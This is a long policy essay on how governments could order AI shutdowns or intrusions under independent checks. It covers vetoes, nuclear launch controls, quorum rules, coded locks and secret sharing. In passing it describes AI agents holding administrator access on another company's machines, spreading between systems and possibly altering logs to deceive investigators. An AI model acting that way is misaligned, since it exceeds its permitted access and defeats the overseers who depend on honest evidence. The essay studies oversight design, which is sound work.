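Some disagreements in an emergency also have little to do with information. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) draw on the coronavirus pandemic in *The Bound Executive* to argue that institutional checks are likely to produce more legitimate and better-reasoned responses than the executive acting alone, especially when the best response is unclear and societies may reasonably differ over how much liberty to give up for protection. They conclude that for many crises, emergency government should be "Madisonian, not Schmittian", meaning that separate institutions should share control.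 A pandemic lasts for months, so their evidence is more relevant to how a government continues its measures than to what it does in the first hour.

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument about responsibility in *Federalist No. 70* (1788), an essay defending the proposed American presidency. He wrote that putting several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others. This is true of committees that issue a single joint decision, but the objection is much weaker when one person gives the order, another approves it, and each signs for their own part. In Rome, for example, a consul appointed the dictator, so Romans could blame the consul for a bad choice and the dictator for a lost battle.

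A single decision-maker does not guarantee a clear answer either. Lutnick alone signed the Fable order, but his export-control chief referred a question about the risk analysis to another unit. The public knew Lutnick was responsible for the order but could not tell whether he deserved blame for it.

### Political restraint

In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argue that law no longer constrains the president very much, but politics does. Healy (2011), in *Hail to the Tyrant*, admits he opened the book with some trepidation, since its first paragraphs treat the legally constrained executive as a thing of the past. Samples, in *After The Rule Of Law*, found the book less alarming than its subtitle, because in its account the president "is not really unbound". Vermeule, quoted by Harvard Law School, expects a presidency that answers directly to the public without becoming "some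 sort of Caesarism". He compares presidents partly to the Tudor monarchs, who had few legal limits but knew that the nation would resist if they pushed it too far.

Posner and Vermeule stress that the need for credibility restrains presidents, as elections do. Voters often cannot tell whether a president is exaggerating a threat, so a president who wants their support may appoint members of the other party, set up an independent commission or publish evidence. This is one of Posner and Vermeule's best points, but it does little to support the case for unchecked power. If honest presidents benefit from letting others examine their decisions, a law that requires such examination burdens them little and mostly inconveniences dishonest ones.

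Political controls can also be quick. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) finds that they work better than legal controls under some conditions, and says that they can sometimes take effect sooner. In June, four House members wrote to Lutnick within a week of his order, whereas the first lawsuit came after 11 days. Still, this kind of political restraint depends on formal checks. The letter had force only because Congress is a separate institution that can hold hearings and change the law.

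The executive's critics worry about panic, harm to minorities, and a "ratchet" in which each emergency leaves the executive with more power than before. *Terror in the Balance* disputes all three. In a 2007 review for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that often opposes executive power, Aziz Huq called the book's arguments cogent but expected many readers to finish it uneasy.

The concern about minorities is the hardest to dismiss. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The government detained about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. Voters re-elected Roosevelt in 1944, and the Supreme Court upheld the removals in *Korematsu v. United States* the following month. Neither politics nor the courts protected the detainees, so Posner and Vermeule can fairly say that the case does not show that judges protect minorities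 better than politics does. Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent that the ruling might do more lasting damage than the order, because later governments could rely on the ruling.

Dyzenhaus similarly worries about weak legal checks in general. He distinguishes a "black hole", where no law limits the government, from a "grey hole", where legal limits exist but are too weak to stop it doing as it likes. He considers grey holes worse because they make uncontrolled power look lawful. The narrow court review open to Anthropic in June comes close to being a grey hole. Dyzenhaus would strengthen review, whereas Posner and Vermeule would mostly leave the matter to politics.

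The Fable order shows another limit of relying on voters. Lutnick aimed it at foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections. Americans lost access too, which probably increased the pressure on him, but a company able to check nationality could have cut off only foreigners. Voters also can't easily punish a secret break-in to someone else's computers, because they may never hear of it.

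### AI crises and presidential power

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture given eight months before the Fable order, Rozenshtein (2025) predicts that AI will greatly enlarge the president's emergency powers. American courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to the first Trump administration's travel bans. Rozenshtein acknowledges some famous exceptions, but thinks the main restraint on presidents was that emergencies were rare and ended. He expects AI to give attackers an advantage over defenders, creating a constant threat that presidents can use to justify permanent powers.

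He imagines a foreign attack on the power grid, banks or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. Congress reacts too late, the details stay secret, and courts defer. Eventually the president's own AI systems may be judging whether there is an emergency.

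Rozenshtein's history partly undercuts his claim that AI will break an old pattern. He notes that the United States has more than 40 national emergencies in effect and that Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force still supports operations abroad. Emergency powers had become permanent well before anyone worried about AI. A more modest prediction, that new kinds of attack could give governments better excuses for keeping these powers, is easier to believe.

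The speed and secrecy of the Fable order match some of what he predicted. One of his suggested remedies is for emergency declarations to expire after 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them. That would not have affected the Fable order, because Lutnick made no such declaration. The time limit would have to apply to the order itself.

Another of his scenarios weakens the argument from speed. At 3:47 am a foreign military AI probes the computers that control an electricity grid. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack under instructions that officials approved beforehand, and disrupts the other country's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, after it has finished, and the president hears about it at breakfast. If an emergency moves that fast, a president acting alone is also too slow. The practical decision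 is then what to authorise software to do, and people can make that decision together beforehand, without hurry.

Rozenshtein also expects AI to give the president much tighter control of the executive branch. Software trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo for agreement with the president's wishes. That would weaken the claim that one office has the best information, since officials who expect such a check are less likely to report bad news. He asks whether the bureaucracy's slowness, independence and expert dissent may protect against tyranny. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies. A president can veto limits on presidential power, and officials can use secrecy to avoid scrutiny or turn human approval into a "rubber stamp".

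### Acting first and acting unchecked

The need for speed is a good reason to let one person act before anyone else approves, but only until others have had time to look at the evidence. Unpredictability is a reason to give that person a broad choice of measures, but not an unlimited term or the power to declare the emergency alone. If the decision should go to whoever knows most at the start, then in an AI incident that may well be an engineer at the company, who can often stop a system without any emergency power. Hamilton's point about responsibility is a reason to make one named person responsible for each decision, but a second person can still decide separately whether the measure may go ahead or continue.

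Only the argument from politics would justify leaving the decision-maker unchecked, because it alone implies that legal checks are unnecessary. The other four concern the drawbacks of checks or the difficulty of designing them. Political restraint works best when the public can see the measure, the people it harms can vote, and a later government can reverse it. Stopping a popular chatbot might meet all three conditions, while secretly entering a foreign company's servers would probably meet none. In Schmitt's extreme case, courts and legislatures cannot function at all and someone takes charge regardless of the law. A shutdown statute can do little about that case and need not give officials unlimited power because of it.

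Reviewing an official's action afterwards is an effective check only if someone can still undo the measure. Copying a company's weights or reading a stranger's files cannot be undone. For measures like these, the case for a single decision-maker needs evidence that the delay in reaching even one more person would be disastrous.

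## What makes a veto independent

A second person's approval protects against a bad order only if that person is free to say no. A law can require five signatures and still leave the decision with one official, if that official can dismiss the other four. A veto is independent when it passes four tests:

- The official who wants the measure cannot remove the veto-holder for refusing.
- The veto-holder has its own information about the case.
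- A refusal stops the measure, in law or in fact.
- The veto-holder does not share a point of failure with the official who wants the measure.

Removal here includes other serious punishments, since someone threatened with losing their budget or next promotion may give way as quickly as someone threatened with losing their job. For the veto-holder to have its own information, it may be enough to see the raw evidence, question the people who gathered it and employ technical staff who can test it, without running a second intelligence service.

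A refusal stops a measure in law if the official has no authority to go ahead without approval. It stops the measure in practice if the veto-holder controls something the measure needs, such as a password or a machine. A refusal can do one without the other. For example, Anthropic could have defeated Lutnick's order in practice by keeping Fable running for foreigners, but this would not have defeated the order in law.

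The last test concerns common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several approvers fail together. Two honest people in different departments will both approve a baseless shutdown if they read the same forged log or rely on the same faulty AI model to interpret the evidence. Approvers who investigate separately may still become unreachable at the same time if one network carries all their messages and it fails.

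Consultation, which is all the House bill requires, does not give the person consulted the power to stop the measure. Advice is weaker still, because the decision-maker need not ask for it. Two-person execution, in which two people must act together to carry out someone else's decision, is easier to mistake for a veto because either person can physically hold up the action. But neither has the authority to ask whether the decision was right.

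### US nuclear launch

American nuclear forces use two-person execution throughout. Their two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does it wrongly. In Minuteman missile launch centres, two officers check each launch order and must operate their switches together.

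The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, including that of the Secretary of Defense, though he would normally confer with military advisers first. He proves his identity with a code on a card he carries, and military staff then send the launch crews a coded order. The crews check that the order is authentic, but they do not see the evidence behind it and have no authority to judge the president's reasons. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

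Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and three of them could refuse without stopping a launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained that launch commands from two crews are enough. This arrangement makes sense as protection against failure to act, since an enemy might have destroyed some of the launch centres.

The two-person rule therefore guards against a rogue officer, a saboteur or a careless technician, but not against a president who is misinformed, reckless or malicious. Similarly, if a company split the controls for shutting down a model between two engineers, one stolen password would no longer be enough to stop the model, but both engineers would still be expected to carry out a minister's unjustified order.

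Senior officers may come closer to having a veto, because they can refuse an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command in charge of nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, he said he did not know exactly. The president could dismiss a general who refused, so the refusal might only delay the order briefly.

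A false alarm on 9 November 1979 shows why approvers also need separate sources of information. Screens at several command centres, including the Pentagon's, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into a warning computer that supplied all of them. Another approver relying on those screens would have seen the same false attack. Officers discovered the mistake within minutes by checking directly with the radars and satellites.

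The usual defence of a president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is a serious one for retaliation, because the president might have only about ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles. It doesn't apply to a first strike that the president has days to consider. In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before any first use, the Secretary of Defense should certify that the order is valid and the Attorney General that it is lawful. This would require two more people to review the decision, though the president can dismiss both.

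Ted Lieu, the lead sponsor of the House AI bill, has also repeatedly sponsored a bill that would bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. This veto would be much more independent than anything in his AI bill, because presidents cannot dismiss members of Congress.

### Three approvers and one superior

The U.S. defence department has veto points for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins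 them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

Under the directive's terms, any one of the three approvers can stop a weapon by refusing. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes because the approvers bring different knowledge. A policy official may notice a diplomatic risk that an engineer would miss, and the engineer may notice that the tests were too easy.

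The senior review helps the Secretary of Defense control the department, but it does much less to restrain a determined secretary or president. Both under secretaries answer to the secretary, and the president can dismiss all three approvers. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, less than halfway through a four-year term. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive is an internal policy that a deputy secretary approved, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

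A 2026 presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The department does not appear to have published an updated version yet.

A refusal by someone whom the president can dismiss still has some value. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they alerted the public to serious wrongdoing, and the outcry soon forced him to surrender tapes he had been withholding. This worked because the resignations were public. If an official resigned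 over a secret break-in to someone's computers, secrecy laws might prevent the official from explaining why.

An official can also avoid a veto by putting a measure in a category that does not need approval. Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which can attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that may be too fast or too numerous for the crew to handle. The boundary can be uncertain, as an example in Just Security shows. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as supervised by an operator, and they can carry out a whole mission without help. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous because of how people choose to use them.

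The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so this review would not apply if the department built an AI agent to break into machines and delete a runaway model. A statute on AI intrusions would need to specify who classifies a measure, and that person should not be the official who wants to carry it out.

Outsiders know little about how the vetoes work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was unwilling to discuss its reviews, so it is hard to say whether the approvers ever refuse.

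### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

For most of the last century, Congress could protect a veto-holder from dismissal by creating an independent commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could remove only for misconduct or a similar failing. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members served seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

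In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these things. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. According to the ABA Journal, he was also removing perceived liberals from other independent agencies and replacing them with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

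Slaughter lost by six votes to three in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone, and that other officials may exercise it for him only if he can dismiss them at will, because otherwise voters could not hold him responsible for what they do. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which called the ruling "grievously wrong", and adds that the ruling effectively ends the requirement for both parties to have seats.

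The decision makes it very hard to give an independent commission the power to order AI shutdowns. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and ordering a company to switch off its model fits that description.

Congress might instead create a commission whose only power is to refuse to approve the secretary's orders. *Slaughter* does not decide whether Congress could protect the commission's members from dismissal, but its reasoning is unfavourable. Roberts recalls that almost every early state governor could act only with a council's consent, and that the framers of the Constitution deliberately rejected this model. A commission whose consent the Secretary of Homeland Security needed would closely resemble those councils. Congress could argue that it may attach conditions to a shutdown power because it need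 not grant one, but the same argument would apply to the FTC's powers, which Congress did not have to create either.

The Supreme Court left a few possibilities open, in a part of the opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join. One is the Federal Reserve. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled five to four that Fed governor Lisa Cook could keep her job while her lawsuit continued. HR Dive explains that the result rested partly on a "long tradition" of making monetary policy independently of the president. A new AI commission would have no such tradition. The ruling is also narrow. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* points out that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case.

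The Court also did not decide whether judges of specialised courts outside the main federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection. It accepted that some bodies Congress creates, including those that only investigate and inform, have no executive power. Congress could therefore probably set up an independent panel of AI experts to examine the evidence for a shutdown and report to Congress. The panel could not stop an abusive order, though it might make the order embarrassing.

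Congress cannot keep the veto for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. To block a particular shutdown order, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Federal judges, whom the president cannot dismiss, are therefore the most obvious candidates for an independent American veto.

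Even if a president can remove a commission's members, its voting rule could slow him down when he wants a particular answer. Suppose three of its five members oppose a measure and two support it. If the measure needs a majority of the members in office, the president can dismiss the three opponents and win by two votes to none. If it needs three approvals regardless of vacancies, he has to appoint someone new and wait for the Senate to confirm them. The three-approval rule should be easier to defend after *Slaughter*, because the president can still dismiss anyone.

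The drawback is that dismissals can leave such a body unable to act. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which then lacked enough members to decide cases for most of the year. An AI commission with too few members could not approve a necessary intervention.

### What another veto changes

The political scientist George Tsebelis offers a general way to work out what an extra approver would change. In *Veto Players* (2002) he defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Each player has a set of options that he or she prefers to leaving things as they are. A change can pass only if it belongs to every player's set:

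possible changes = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

Here *A*ᵢ is the set of changes that player *i* would accept, and ∩ means "what the sets have in common". Adding a player can shrink the common set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. Tsebelis concludes that policy tends to become more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their views diverge.

Suppose officials rate possible measures against an AI system from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (shut down everything), and each prefers measures closer to their ideal. A secretary whose ideal is 8 would prefer any measure on the scale to doing nothing. A deputy whose ideal is 7 would too, so giving the deputy a veto changes nothing. An outside reviewer whose ideal is 2 would accept only measures below 4, because anything above 4 is further from 2 than doing nothing is. If the reviewer has a veto, the secretary can get at most a measure just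 below 4.

A fourth approver with an ideal of 5 would again change nothing. Tsebelis calls this absorption. When a new player's ideal lies between those of existing veto players, the new veto rules out nothing they would all have accepted. One approver with different priorities can therefore restrain a secretary more than a dozen loyal deputies could. But an approver whose ideal is 0 would block every measure, however strong the evidence. The person who drafts the order also keeps an advantage, since the others can only accept or reject it.

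Tsebelis was mainly explaining how governments make laws and budgets, and his model fits emergencies imperfectly. It assumes that the players know what they are choosing between, but in an AI incident it is often hard to tell what is happening. An approver who shared the secretary's priorities but had better evidence would add nothing in the example, yet might spot a forged report. Absorption is thus a better guide to whether a veto will prevent abuse than to whether it will prevent mistakes. The status quo may also be getting worse by the minute if an agent is already spreading between companies' machines.

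The model does show that vetoes protect whatever happens by default. Before a shutdown, the default is that the AI keeps running, so requiring several approvals makes a shutdown harder. Once an open-ended order is in force, the default is that the AI stays off. If several agencies must agree to lift the order, any one of them can prolong it. The Fable order might easily have lasted longer than 18 days if Lutnick had needed two other departments' consent to withdraw it. A law that guards against wrongful use should require agreement to start or continue a measure, but let any one of the approvers end it.

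### Deadlock and capture

Critics of vetoes can point to Poland. From 1652 a single deputy in the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had agreed, a right known as the *liberum veto*. Foreign powers, including Russia, could paralyse the country by bribing a few deputies. Poland abolished the veto in its constitution of 1791, too late to save the state from partition.

The Polish case combines deadlock, in which nothing can pass, with capture, in which a veto-holder serves some private or partisan interest. An AI company would have an obvious interest in capturing a reviewer who could veto shutdown orders against it. It might offer well-paid jobs to former reviewers, for instance, and the government would probably need to recruit reviewers from the industry. The Supreme Court raises a related doubt in *Slaughter*, arguing that agencies the president cannot control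 are still subject to politics and often end up more dependent on Congress.

A captured veto-holder can refuse to authorise emergency powers but cannot shut anything down itself. Capture by industry therefore mainly increases the risk that the powers go unused when they are needed, while capture by the government removes the protection against wrongful use. Fixed terms, a ban on owning AI shares and a waiting period before taking industry jobs would reduce both risks somewhat, but strict rules might put off the few people with the right expertise.

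Deputies can prevent deadlock when nobody can reach the veto-holder. The law can name two or three in advance and set the order in which to call them. Deputies need as much independence as the person they replace, so the official who wants the measure should not choose them. That official should also be allowed to call a deputy only when the veto-holder is unreachable. Otherwise the official could treat a refusal as an absence and keep calling deputies until one agreed.

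Deadlines can limit delays in approval. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, an area where approvals have historically been slow (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval step must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approver has not answered within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office.

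A thirty-day deadline would be useless against an attack like the one in July, but a statute could apply the same rules with a one-hour deadline. It is harder to decide what should happen if the veto holder doesn't reply in time. If silence counts as consent, the official who wants the measure may be tempted to ask in the middle of the night, when a reply is unlikely. That risk might be acceptable for throttling a model, which is easy to undo. For seizing weights or entering a stranger's computer, silence should instead pass the request to a substitute. Hegseth's solution of referring delays to the secretary's office would not suit an independent veto, because it returns the decision to the person the veto is supposed to restrain.

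Another part of the memorandum is easier to adapt. It requires approvers to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues if testing suggests a low or manageable risk. Similarly, a veto-holder who doubted the case for a general shutdown could let the government cut off one customer for 24 hours while engineers looked for better evidence. This option makes refusing the general shutdown less risky, so a cautious veto-holder should be more willing to refuse.

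A second route to a decision helps when the first body refuses to do its job. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* gives an example from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect workers who report AI dangers. A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal court, so a hostile department could delay the case but not block it indefinitely. The article acknowledges that the department might still rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, and that spreading authority around can slow good policies as well as bad ones.

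An emergency version could let the government take a refused request to one other independent body, such as a panel of judges on call. The government would have to tell that body about the first refusal and the reasons for it, and accept a second refusal unless it found new evidence. If it could keep applying until someone approved, nobody would really have a veto.

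## How many should have to agree, and how keys can enforce it

Once a legislature has found approvers who are free to refuse, it must decide how many of them have to say yes. Under a quorum rule, written *k*-of-*n*, a measure may go ahead when at least *k* of *n* named parties approve it. Blocking a measure takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, so five-of-five gives every approver a veto, while three-of-five requires three approvers to refuse.

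### The arithmetic for five approvers

Let *p* be the probability that one approver says yes, and suppose that the approvers make up their minds independently. The probability that at least *k* of *n* say yes is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of groups of *i* people that one can pick from *n*. For example, C(5, 3) = 10, because one can pick ten groups of three from five people.

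Suppose an official makes a baseless request and each of five approvers has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing. Under three-of-five, the request succeeds with probability

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 0.008 per cent. In a real emergency, *p* is the chance that an approver is reachable and says yes. The table puts that at 90 per cent.

| Approvals needed | Baseless requests that succeed | Real emergencies in which the measure goes ahead |
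|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | close to nil | 59.0% |

The 2 and 90 per cent are illustrative, and real approvers could be much better or worse. A single official with the same failings would agree to 2 per cent of baseless requests and act in 90 per cent of real emergencies. Three-of-five does better on both counts, because a measure can't start on one person's mistake and can still go ahead when two people are absent. Two-of-five and four-of-five also do better on both counts. But one-of-five lets through nearly five times as many baseless requests as the single official, and five-of-five misses about four times as many real emergencies.

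The theory behind this comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, study how an organisation's structure combines the errors people make when they reject good projects or accept bad ones. They compare a "polyarchy", where any one of several people can approve a project, with a "hierarchy", where every level must approve it. A polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones, like the first row of the table. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add committees, which can require any level of agreement in between, and look for the best level. They count the time members spend on evaluation as a cost. In an emergency, damage may also grow while members deliberate, and this can matter much more than their wages.

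The best quorum depends on *H*, the harm that a justified measure prevents, and *D*, the damage that an unjustified one does. If half of all requests are justified, the table's figures give a one-of-five rule the lowest expected loss only when *H* is more than about 200 times *D*. As *D* grows relative to *H*, two-of-five is best until *D* is about twice *H*, then three-of-five until *D* is about 950 times *H*. Unanimity is best only when *D* is more than 400,000 times *H*. The exact crossing points mean little because the inputs are invented, but the intermediate quorums are best over a very wide range of ratios.

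### One forged report

These results depend on the approvers erring independently. Now suppose that with 1 per cent of baseless requests comes a forged report good enough to deceive everyone. Under three-of-five, the chance of wrongful use becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00008 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 per cent, which is some 130 times the earlier figure. Requiring all five to agree leaves it at 1 per cent, and so would adding fifty more people who read the same report.

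Common-cause failure can also prevent a necessary measure. If a network outage has a 5 per cent chance of cutting off all five approvers during a real emergency, a three-of-five rule works in 94.2 per cent of emergencies instead of 99.1 per cent, and no choice of *k* can raise that above 95 per cent.

AI incidents are particularly prone to this problem because the evidence is usually logs from machines that an intruder may control. An agent with administrator-level access, which OpenAI's agents had at Hugging Face in July, might be able to alter those logs before investigators read them. Five approvers reading the same altered logs would be little better than one.

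A law could remedy this by making one approver's consent mandatory and requiring that person to check the facts through a separate channel, for example by telephoning the company under attack. If this caught half of the forgeries, wrongful use would fall to about 0.5 per cent. However, the mandatory approver's absence would block the measure. If a measure needed that approver and any two of the other four, it would go ahead in only about 90 per cent of real emergencies. If missed calls caused the whole shortfall, adding one deputy as easy to reach as the principal would raise the figure to 98.6 per cent.

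Approvers should share facts before voting, because one of them may notice an impossible timestamp that the others missed. They should probably not share their votes, since an early yes from a respected colleague tempts others to agree without checking the evidence. Even then, three deceived approvers can outvote the one who spotted the forgery. For an irreversible measure, the law could let any approver who identifies a specific flaw in the evidence delay the vote for half an hour while engineers check it.

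### Different numbers for different measures

One quorum for every power would be too strict for a brief pause or too lax for a break-in. The approvals required should rise with the damage that a mistake would do and with how hard it is to reverse. They should also rise with the temptation to abuse the power. If pressure from a president raised each approver's chance of wrongly agreeing from 2 to 20 per cent, three-of-five would let through 5.8 per cent of baseless requests and four-of-five only 0.7 per cent. A scheme for five approvers might look like this:

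| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pause a test, throttle a model or cut off one customer for up to 24 hours | Any one of five |
| Keep a model off for longer | Three of five, with a new vote at each renewal |
| Enter other people's computers or seize weights | Four of five, including one who has checked the evidence separately |
| Lift a measure | Any one of five can force a vote, and the measure ends unless three vote to keep it |

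Under the first rule, almost one baseless request in ten would succeed. That is tolerable for a measure that ends the next day and does little harm, but not for switching off a model that hospitals use, even for an hour. The law should therefore define the measures covered by this rule by likely harm as well as duration, and it should stop officials from imposing one 24-hour pause after another.

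Restarting needs its own rule because the risks are different. Letting any one approver end a measure is the best protection against an unjustified order, and it suits most intrusions, where stopping early at worst means having to ask again. But if a shutdown is justified and each approver has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to lift, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that somebody restarts a dangerous model (the table's first row). Under the rule in the last row, a lone approver can force a vote but can't decide the result alone, and keeping the model off still takes three votes.

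Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose similar asymmetries for an agreement between states. Each AI chip would carry a small extra processor that enforces rules on what the chip may compute. Every approver, probably a major state or bloc, would have to sign any change to the rules. The rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without current rules would lock itself. If renewing the old rules also took every signature, one state could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless it got what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority, or even a single approver, extend the rules already in force.

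Under the easier extension rule, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, it lets any two extract concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest chips that can prove which rules they are running, and signing devices that will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of those devices to further research.

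### Getting an answer in time

Under a three-of-five rule, the wait is as long as the third-fastest reply. If the approvers answer after 4 minutes, 9 minutes, 15 minutes, 40 minutes and 6 hours, a three-of-five decision takes 15 minutes and a unanimous one takes 6 hours. This assumes that the official contacts all five at once. Calling them one after another would add the waits together and let the official start with whoever is easiest to persuade.

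A three-of-five panel already has two substitutes, but they don't help if the same event makes all the members unreachable. Five officials in Washington will probably all be asleep at 3 am, so a duty rota or members in different time zones would help more than a sixth member in the same city. Each approver should also have a way to answer that doesn't depend on the systems under attack. Courts face a similar problem with urgent warrant applications, which on-call judges can often hear by telephone.

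Some incidents will move too fast for a phone call, but the approvers can agree on a plan beforehand. For example, they might allow the operator to cut an AI agent's network access for up to six hours if two separate monitoring systems both show the agent using stolen credentials outside its test environment. The plan should name the trigger, the permitted measure, the systems it covers and the date the approval expires. Someone not involved should then review each use. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responders, adopted after the July incident, is an internal version of such a plan.

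Approving a plan in advance lets the approvers judge at a calmer moment, but it gives them less control because they are approving a type of case instead of an actual one. A vague trigger such as "a serious AI threat" would leave the official to decide when it applies. A precise trigger is easier to apply honestly, but an attacker who learns it can try to fake the signals that set it off. Advance approval therefore suits short, reversible measures, but not a break-in or a nationwide shutdown. The approvers could still save time on these drastic measures by agreeing in advance what evidence they would want to see before consenting.

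### Locks that wait for a code

An official who ignores a quorum breaks the law but may still be able to carry out the measure. A lock can make that physically difficult without the required approvals. The best-known locks of this kind protect nuclear weapons. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found U.S. nuclear bombs loaded on an allied aircraft that was ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

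The American answer was the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes these links as systems that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without first entering an authorised code. The first were three-digit combination locks. Later models took codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The designers worried less about someone guessing the code than about someone wiring around the lock, so they buried it deep inside the weapon.

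A permissive action link separates possession of a weapon from authority to use it. It does not restrain whoever controls the codes, so it does not limit a president's sole authority. It can also prevent a justified use if the code does not arrive. For a long time, the U.S. Navy did not use these locks on its submarines at sea, partly because communication with the submarines was unreliable and partly because the weapons were unlikely to be captured.

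A lock also protects only against people who don't know its code. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had for years kept the missiles' unlock code set to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied it. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair was confusing permissive action links with separate "use control systems". The story is therefore poor evidence about the links themselves, though a lock would not restrain a crew who all knew its code.

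Some early links had four-digit codes that two people could split, with each knowing half. This is a crude way to share a secret, because someone who knows half the code has only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000, and half of it may be lost if either person dies.

### Sharing a secret without revealing it

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It works for any quorum, but a two-of-three example is the easiest to follow. The example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

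Let the secret be 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. The three holders receive the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

- The first share is 7 + 3 = 10.
- The second share is 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- The third share is 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the secret. The value at 0 is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2. The first two holders therefore calculate 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which becomes 7 after subtracting 11.

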